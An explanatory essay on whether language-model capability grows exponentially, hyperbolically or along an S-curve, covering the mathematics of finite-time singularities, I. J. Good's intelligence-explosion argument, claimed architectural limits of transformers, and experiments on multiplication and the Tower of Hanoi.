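# Whether language-model capability grows exponentially or hyperbolically, and what that means for singularity forecasts

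## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the two sides of the dispute

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text one small piece at a time. Their test scores have risen for years, and some researchers expect this rise to lead to a technological singularity, a period in which AI drives change too fast for anyone to foresee. Critics reply that a machine for predicting words cannot cause one. People who trust the measurements disagree among themselves about whether the curve is a steady exponential, a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a particular date, or an S-curve that will flatten out.

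### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network. After each prediction, an algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. Developers don't write in the grammar or the facts by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

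The product is a base model, which behaves quite unlike a chatbot. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper asked GPT-2, an early base model, who was president in 1880. It continued her sentence in the style of a history book, inventing a president who had resigned under fire. In ordinary text, a question is often followed by something other than an answer.

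Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by training it further. They show it examples of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of progress since January 2025 to this later training and to using more computing power when the model is run, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Developers can also connect a model to a browser, a memory or a computer's command line so that it can work through a task as an agent, though it still generates its output one token at a time.

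### One equation for the growth curves

A single equation covers most of the curves in the dispute:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the quantity being measured, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a positive constant. The growth exponent p sets how strongly the current level of x affects that speed. At p = 0 the level has no effect, so x grows linearly. At p = 1/2, x grows as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth.

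At p = 1 the speed is proportional to the level. The solution is

x = x₀·e^(kt)

where x₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth. The doubling time is about 0.69/k, and it stays the same whether x is one or one million. The curve gets as high as anyone likes, given time, but there is no date at which it reaches infinity.

Above p = 1 there is such a date. Dividing both sides of the equation by x^p and integrating gives

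1/x^(p−1) = 1/x₀^(p−1) − (p−1)·k·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, so it must hit zero at some moment T. The left-hand side can only approach zero if x grows without bound. Rearranged, the solution is

x = C/(T − t)^q, with q = 1/(p − 1)

where C is a constant fixed by k and p. This is hyperbolic growth, and T is its finite-time singularity. With p = 2 the power q is 1 and the curve is the ordinary hyperbola of school mathematics; with p = 1.5, q is 2. As p comes down towards 1, T moves off into the indefinite future.

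Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and first double after 12 months. One keeps doubling every 12 months. The other doubles in 12 months, then 6, then 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The second quantity follows x = 24/(24 − t), which is the case p = 2.

| Month | Doubling every 12 months | Doublings of 12, 6, 3 ... months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
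| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 23.81 | 3.96 | 128 |
| 24 | 4 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity completes its seventh doubling less than six days before month 24, and in the formula infinitely many more doublings follow in the remaining days. Over the first year, though, the two curves never differ by more than about 6%, and the exponential is slightly ahead for most of that year. Someone with noisy measurements at month 12 would have little chance of telling which curve they were on.

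Doubling times halve only when p = 2. In general, each doubling takes 1/2^(p−1) times as long as the one before. At p = 1.1, each doubling is only about 7% shorter than the last, and a quantity that first doubles in 12 months takes about 15 years to reach its singularity. So we can infer very little about the date of a singularity just from knowing that growth is hyperbolic.

Shrinking doubling times also don't guarantee that growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose the nth doubling takes 12/n months, so that the first five take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The sum of these times eventually passes any total, so there is no month by which infinitely many doublings have happened. Growth is still very fast, with the tenth doubling ending around month 35 and the hundredth around month 62. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), derives growth of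 this type from the equation dx/dt = x·log(x), whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. Similarly, if a quantity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, its growth speeds up but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Superexponential growth includes all growth with shrinking doubling times, and hyperbolic growth is one type of it. Writers often treat the two as the same because every superexponential case of the power-law equation above is hyperbolic.

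The S-curve needs one more term:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K)

K is the ceiling on x. When x is at 1% of K, its percentage growth rate is 99% of what it would be without a ceiling. At 10% of K, the rate is still 90% of the no-ceiling rate, and the curve keeps getting steeper until x reaches half of K. Early data therefore look exponential and are almost no help in estimating K.

Any physical quantity must eventually meet a limit on its growth. Anders Sandberg points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. He finds the case for a ceiling less obvious for knowledge. Hyperbolic growth can also flatten. Ord adds a damping term to faster-than-exponential equations and gets a curve that rises sharply and then levels off.

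The shape of the growth curve depends on the choice of x. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength based on the odds of winning, and Ord notes that the same programs have improved exponentially on that underlying measure. If x goes to infinity at time T, so does log x, so taking logarithms doesn't remove the singularity. For growth that stays finite, a claim that AI ability "is exponential" means little without a specified scale.

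### What "singularity" means

T is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a formula gives infinity. Some economists have rejected every model with p above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, since a hyperbola can describe growth accurately for a while and then stop applying. People routinely use exponentials the same way. On this reading, T is the date by which some factor missing from the equation must have begun to control growth. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity.

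The technological singularity is an older and looser idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He used it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our old models must be discarded". Vinge called the process an "exponential runaway", but his argument does not require strictly exponential growth.

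Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the emergence of superintelligence. Another is the midpoint of an S-curve, so a forecast that growth will level off is still compatible with a kind of singularity. Yet another is infinite progress in finite time, which by his account few if any people find plausible. He complains that readers have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assume the word must refer to a mathematical infinity.

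The meaning that matters most for AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition many later quotations omit. Good also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

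In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats Good's explosion as the core meaning of "singularity" and breaks the argument into three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as people; if there is, AI more intelligent than any person will soon follow; and if that exists, AI far beyond it will follow in turn. Each premise assumes that no war, ban or lack of will gets in the way. Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design their successors faster and the doubling times halve, as in the 12-6-3 example. Either explosion could happen without the other.

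Good's passage contains no growth rate or equation, and an intelligence explosion need not follow a hyperbola. A faster pace alone might be enough to cause trouble. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, so each year brings a decade's worth of progress at the old rate. Conversely, a hyperbola fitted to some AI statistic is weak evidence for Good's explosion unless there is reason to think the statistic measures the ability to design better AI.

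### Parts against trends

People who expect no singularity from language models often argue that a next-token predictor can only produce statistically likely continuations of text that people have already written, and that such prediction will never amount to the independent thought that Good's machine needs. Tyler Austin Harper made a version of this argument in *The Atlantic* in June 2025, writing that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". One reader who objected to Piper's article argued more technically that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of its development, and that later training shifts the probabilities but nearly all the information is already in the base model.

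This argument is reasonable, because how a machine is built sometimes determines what it can do, however much it has improved recently. Steam engines could have become more efficient for a century without exceeding the thermodynamic limit on heat engines. If next-token prediction has a comparable limit, and that limit is below what an intelligence explosion requires, capability growth will fall below the trend when models reach it.

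The opposing view is that nobody has shown such a limit, and that until someone does, what models have done is the better guide. Piper argues that a model trained to follow instructions and rewarded for correct answers no longer does what a base model does. She also points to her own use of an AI agent, which was finding and fixing bugs in a video game for her while she wrote. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), says that people who argue from parts confuse the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either.

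Part of this dispute is about the word "understand" and is not relevant here, because Chalmers defines intelligence, for the purposes of Good's argument, by behaviour and outputs. A system with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. A component argument is therefore relevant to the singularity only if it implies a limit on what the system can do.

The case for trusting trends also has a weakness, because trends end. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Alexander's blog, offers a rule for guessing when. Someone who knows nothing about geysers walks past one with a sign saying that it last erupted ten minutes ago. They have arrived at a random point in the cycle and are as likely to be in the first half as the second, so their median guess for the remaining wait is another ten minutes. By the same reasoning, the median guess for a trend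 is that it will last about as long again as it already has. The rule holds only for someone with no other relevant knowledge. People who argue from the parts believe they have such knowledge, and the two camps mainly disagree about whether they do.

A person can accept the trends without expecting a singularity. Piper says someone can drop the "word predictor" description and still doubt that AI will have dramatic effects on work. Accepting the trends also leaves open which curve capability will follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If that doubling time stays constant, the measure grows about 380-fold in five years. If seven months is instead the first doubling of a hyperbola with p = 2, the formula reaches infinity fourteen months after that doubling began. On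 an S-curve, growth over five years could be almost any factor below 380, depending on where the ceiling is. Published extrapolations cover the whole range, including a half-joking 2026 blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, that fitted hyperbolas to five AI metrics and named a day in 2034.

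## Arguments that a language model's parts limit what it can do

A component argument is an inference from what a system is made of to what it cannot do. Such an argument can rule out a singularity only if three premises are true: language models have a certain feature, such as a fixed number of layers; no system with that feature can do some particular task, however large it grows; and designing better AI requires doing that task.

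### From parts to wholes

Many arguments about a model's components don't show that a task is out of reach, because they rely on the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a whole lacks a property because each part lacks it. For example, someone might conclude that a network can't do arithmetic because no unit in it understands arithmetic, or that a whole essay is guesswork because each word is only a guess. But a pocket calculator can multiply even though none of its transistors can, and a mathematician can follow a proof even though no single neuron can.

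The physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972) is the classic account of why this inference fails. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples is superconductivity, which involves a vast number of electrons acting together and which nobody would find by studying one electron. But many large collections of electrons never superconduct, so Anderson's argument gives no reason to expect any particular ability from a large network.

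A valid component argument proves something about every possible arrangement of the parts. The simplest artificial neuron, for example, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, it can't output 1 when exactly one of them is on and 0 in every other case. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ is at least 0. With only one input on, the output must be 1, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Training can't help, because this is true for every choice of weights and threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much broader results of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969).

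A second layer removes the limit. One neuron detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and an output neuron fires when the first neuron fires and the second doesn't. The proof was correct, but it applied only to networks with a single layer, and people could build networks with more.

The best-known argument that a computer's parts limit what it can do dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He asked who could be sure that their own original work did not simply grow out of what they had been taught. He also answered the claim that a machine can never surprise us, reporting that machines often surprised him, usually because he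 had calculated carelessly. He thought people who found this claim convincing were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

A machine can surprise its owner without producing anything of value, so surprise is a weak answer to Lovelace. Turing gives a better one later in the paper, where he suggests building a machine that learns like a child and expects its teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. Language models fit this description fairly well, since nobody wrote down the methods the finished network uses.

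### What training on the next word implies

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Much of it is about the energy that large models use and the prejudices in their training text. The phrase that lasted, "stochastic parrot", comes from a passage describing a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has seen, using statistics about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

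Bender and Alexander Koller had argued for the underlying idea a year earlier with a story about an octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to impersonate one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has encountered only words and never the things they refer to. This is a prediction about outputs, so it is relevant here, unlike a dispute over the word "understand".

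The training objective is much less restrictive than "only predicts the next word" suggests. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. Training favours any internal process that lowers the average penalty. Suppose the text reads "3,817 × 46 =". There are far too many such multiplications to memorise, so a network that works out 175,582 gets a lower penalty than one that produces plausible digits. Training won't necessarily find a way to multiply, though, and may settle on a cruder rule that does well enough on most of the text.

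Producing one token at a time doesn't limit what a model can do either. The probability of any text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second given the first, and so on to the end. A mathematician answering questions by keyboard therefore also has a next-token distribution, and a machine that matched it perfectly would prove the same theorems. Later training does shift the probabilities, as Piper's critic said, but so does any improvement, including one that raises the probability of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two.

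The physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued similarly in a debate with the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, which The Decoder reported. Brown said that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers analysing the networks find internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. LeCun replied that the models still lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality.

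A better objection is that a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes. Imitation might then stop at about human level, and Good's machine has to go beyond it. The computer-security researcher Carlini (2025) cites a counterexample from chess in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, written a week before he joined Anthropic. Language models trained on games by players up to a low skill level learned to play better than any of those players. A plausible explanation is that weak players make different mistakes, so the move they choose most often in a position is better than the move one of them would typically make.

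Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further. When a model is rewarded for right answers, as Carlini says DeepSeek's reasoning model r1 was, human text doesn't limit what it is trained to achieve. But something has to check the answers, which is easy for a sum and hard for a theory of history. Carlini says that producing new knowledge is perhaps the last barrier he can think of, but that he has trouble stating it formally because so much new work, including some of his own most interesting papers, applies old ideas to different problems.

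### How deep one pass can go

Another argument is that the design of language models limits how much computing they can do before they answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, all token positions gather information from earlier positions at the same time. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't add layers. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) concludes that these models have "weak representational power" because the number of steps between input and output is constant.

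In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this into a theorem by comparing the transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Their circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least (or at most) a given number of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems such circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for inputs of any length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

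Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems that a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. Each unit in such a circuit can read all the outputs of earlier layers, count the relevant ones and output yes or no. A longer problem may use many more units per layer, but not more layers. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Real models meet this assumption because their precision is fixed.

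TC⁰ includes useful operations such as multiplying long numbers and sorting lists. If some standard but unproved conjectures are true, it does not include solving systems of linear equations or deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The theorem concerns exact solutions for inputs of every length, so a model may still handle small cases. Merrill and Sabharwal also suspected that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Developers could train transformers at enormous scale because of that parallelism, so redesigning them to avoid these limits might not be easy.

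Their proof does not cover a model that reads its own output, as chatbots do. Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, so a chain of thought lets one pass continue where the last one stopped. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a model can compute for an input of n tokens.

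| Reasoning tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| Proportional to n | Every task a finite-state machine can do, and some others |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The proof that the longer chains suffice has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each reasoning token records one step of the machine. To read a position on the tape, the transformer searches its earlier output for the last symbol written there. The construction needs idealised attention and a small change to the standard design. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them.

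Imitating a Turing machine is slow because the machine has to move along its tape one cell at a time to reach stored data. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer can take about t² steps on a Turing machine. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) found constructions that need only about t·log²t tokens when the input is no longer than the running time. For a program of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. The result applies to three variants of the transformer: one whose width grows slowly with the length of the problem, one that reasons in vectors instead of words, and one with an added recurrent layer, which carries a running state from token to token.

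*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models depend on their written reasoning. One task amounts to following five objects through a long series of shuffles, each one of 60 allowed rearrangements, and stating the overall result. This is easy for someone who writes down the arrangement after every shuffle. In theory, a model limited to a fixed number of passes does no better than guessing once the series is long enough, and a guess is right one time in 60. Small transformers that had learned to write out the running result solved every length from 8 to 128 shuffles, but fell to chance when the researchers erased that text before the answer. Models that didn't write out the running result succeeded only on short series, though those with more layers could handle longer ones.

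On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the reasoning lowered open-weight models' accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model can reach on those problems in one pass, so this result supports the theory less strongly than the shuffling result does. It is still evidence against the idea that reasoning text mostly doesn't contribute to the answer.

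So LeCun's point about computation holds for a single token but not for a whole answer. Models still have a finite context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. Carlini compares this to a laptop's finite memory, which technically keeps the laptop from being a universal computer, though hardly anyone notices in practice.

### Errors that pile up

If long reasoning is the way around the depth limit, then long reasoning has to be reliable, and LeCun's best-known argument says that it can't be. Each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

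P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, about a page of text, the probability of a correct answer is 0.99^500, or 0.66%. The probability halves every 69 tokens. Reducing e to 0.001 raises it to 61% for 500 tokens, but for 5,000 tokens it is only 0.67%. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. LeCun himself stated the independence assumption on a version of the slide for a New York University seminar, according to PPC Land.

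Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the uniform error rate. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and they argue that errors on the other tokens fade away as context builds up. With k key tokens their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. This helps less than it seems to. Suppose 45 of the 500 tokens are key tokens and all the errors fall on them. To keep the average at 1%, the key tokens need an error rate of 11%, and the chance of a correct answer is then about 0.5%, slightly worse than before. The formula escapes exponential decay only if key tokens become a smaller and smaller share of longer texts. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured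 k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent makes a far bigger difference. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let e be the chance per token of going off track and r the chance per token of noticing the mistake and getting back. The probability of being on track at token n is

r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) · (1 − r − e)^n

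The last term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the probability settles at r/(r + e) and stays there. With e = 0.01:

| Chance of recovery per token (r) | On track at token 500 | On track at token 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Whether recovering from an error counts depends on what the text is for. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the compounding argument and assumes that later tokens can never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable when measuring how closely an output matches a reference text word for word. But for a mathematics problem, a chain of thought with a mistake and a later correction is as good as one without the mistake.

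An outside check, such as the tests programmers run on their code, helps even more. If the 500 tokens are split into ten steps of 50, each step comes out right with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. If a program can test each step and the model gets up to six attempts at it, all ten steps succeed about 96% of the time, and the model generates roughly 820 tokens on average instead of 500.

The calculation assumes that the test is reliable and that fresh attempts fail for different reasons. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that the second assumption often holds for slips in reasoning, where a majority vote over several attempts raises accuracy, but not for gaps in knowledge, where every attempt goes wrong in the same way. Compounding errors therefore remain a serious problem for long tasks if nobody can detect the mistakes until the end.

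### A proof that learning from people is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim. If their proof works, no method of machine learning, present or future, can feasibly produce a human-like mind from data about human behaviour. Nothing in it is specific to transformers or to next-token prediction.

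"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any learning method and draw unlimited error-free samples from a distribution D, where each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, below some maximum size, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and Ingenia is allowed to fail some of the time. According to the theorem, this task is intractable, because the resources needed grow faster than any polynomial as situations get more complex, and soon become astronomical.

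The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem supplies samples of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either a small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than random guessing. An earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that determining which case holds is intractable. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Given the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", it would produce a program that could be tested on fresh samples. If the program did better than random guessing, the perfect predictor would have to exist, and if repeated runs never produced such a program, it almost certainly wouldn't. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia has no such method.

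Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is impressive in casual use but wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to abilities such as language and reasoning, and rule out building a mind piece by piece.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the step that feeds the strings to the learner. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones unrelated to anything people do. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on those strings, so the proof does not reach a contradiction. The proof uses the letter D for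 both distributions, which makes the change from one to the other easy to miss.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it were sound, would also rule out tasks that neural networks already do. Every step still follows if "human behaviour" is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The theorem does establish that no efficient method can learn every function from examples, but computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

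This defeats the proof as published. To repair it, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and explain why no learner's built-in preferences for certain patterns could suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy considers one possible repair, based on the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms whose outputs look random. But people generally do that with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the training data include the written steps. He does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible. Even a repaired theorem would not by itself undermine Good's argument, because a machine could be better than people at designing AI while behaving nothing like them.

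### From a limit to a forecast

Carlini finds it hard to put an upper bound on what language models can do because he finds no known law that sets one. By contrast, physical laws explain why taller towers and hot-air balloons will never reach the moon, even though each gets closer. For language models, he finds only a series of limits that people expected to hold. Around 2021, he was himself sure that next-token training couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down now which achievement would change their mind.

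The failed predictions of a limit are weaker evidence against one than they seem. Most were guesses, and wrong guesses about where a limit lies don't show that none exists. Carlini himself still believes that something fundamental will stop exponential growth in capability, though he admits to having "no earthly idea" what it will be. He is also unsure who has the burden of proof once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude. Growth can also stop without reaching a fundamental limit. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years and then fell by half within another five, though the physics of rocketry hadn't changed.

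The limits that mathematicians have proved remain valid, but engineers have found ways to work around them. A limit therefore counts against an intelligence explosion only if it applies to the whole system that would do the research. That system includes the model's reasoning text, which is enough to overcome the one-pass depth limit. It also includes tools, so a model that can't multiply long numbers unaided, a well-tested weakness, can write a line of code that does. The system also has memory outside the context window, such as files of notes the model writes and later rereads.

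Retraining and redesign pose a harder problem for arguments about a model's components. LeCun says the compounding problem needs a major redesign, but redesigning AI systems is part of AI researchers' work. If language models could help find the design that replaces them, an intelligence explosion could happen even if its later stages involved no language models. LeCun predicts in his slides that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. His argument concerns which machines will do it and, by implication, how soon.

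Some limits would remain despite all of this. Polynomial-length reasoning gives a transformer only the power of an ordinary computer, so problems that are intractable for every computer remain intractable for it. As far as anyone knows, they are intractable for human researchers too, so they might limit how far an explosion goes but wouldn't keep machines below the human level. He and colleagues also prove that, on tasks like the shuffles, the tokens of a successful chain must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. Adding more chips in parallel can't eliminate these rounds. This constrains the speed of an explosion more than its extent, and human thought is sequential as well.

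The limit must also constrain AI research in particular. A system that is wrong 98% of the time still makes progress in research if one idea in fifty works and each test takes little time and computing power. If each test takes months on scarce chips, the system has to choose well without quick feedback, and compounding errors could seriously slow progress. Scarce computing power might also slow research by itself, whatever the model's architecture. A component argument would have to show that research depends on some task that the whole system cannot do, and that nothing else can replace that task. A proof would first need a mathematical description of what AI research requires. Guerzhoy found that human behaviour lacks such a description, and nobody has supplied one for research either.

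## Tests of those limits in experiments and in use

Although nobody has defined AI research mathematically, experimenters can use smaller tasks to test individual arguments for these limits. They pick a task that a language model supposedly can't do, make it steadily harder and record where the model fails. A failure is evidence of a lasting limit only if the test was fair and later models fail too.

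### Multiplication and logic puzzles

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early experiment, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem: multiplying long numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two neighbours. A known procedure solves each kind, and the researchers drew it as a graph of intermediate results. The length of the graph's longest path is the number of steps that must be done one after another.

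Accuracy was nearly perfect on the smallest problems and fell almost to zero on the largest. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. To rule out insufficient training as the cause, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the problem sizes it was trained on but still failed at larger ones. The same happened when the training examples showed every step of the working. The researchers also continued one training run for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether the model would eventually learn the general rule, but it did not.

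Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns. Correct answers tended to involve partial calculations that had appeared often in training. The models also learned shortcuts, such as getting the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers. For one size of multiplication problem outside the training range, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

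*Faith and Fate* adds a theoretical argument that errors must accumulate. Let ε be the chance of getting a step wrong and c the chance of returning to the right answer after a mistake. Over many steps, the probability of being right settles no higher than

c/(c + ε)

This is the same expression as r/(r + e) in the recovery model described earlier, so the disagreement is only about how often models recover. Dziri and colleagues assumed that a model recovers only by luck. With ε = 1% and c = 0.01%, the limit is about 1%, compared with the 91% calculated earlier for a model with a 10% chance of repairing a mistake.

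Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that transformers can in principle solve all three tasks, so the failure they found was one of learning. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traced the cause by reverse-engineering a transformer that had succeeded. Its trainers had used "implicit chain-of-thought", in which a model first learns with written steps and then learns to work without them. This model had learned to combine digits that are far apart in the text, which ordinary training does little to encourage. Adding a suitable bias to the training fixed the problem. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the format instead. If the digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. That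 network isn't a standard transformer, but its success shows that much of the difficulty came from writing the multiplication as a single line of text.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning, using four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, N actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

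Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to roughly zero beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the models might face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

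Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism. Lawsen also argued that long answers were hitting output limits, or that models were cutting them short to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly in under 5,000 tokens, though the reply reports only a few trials.

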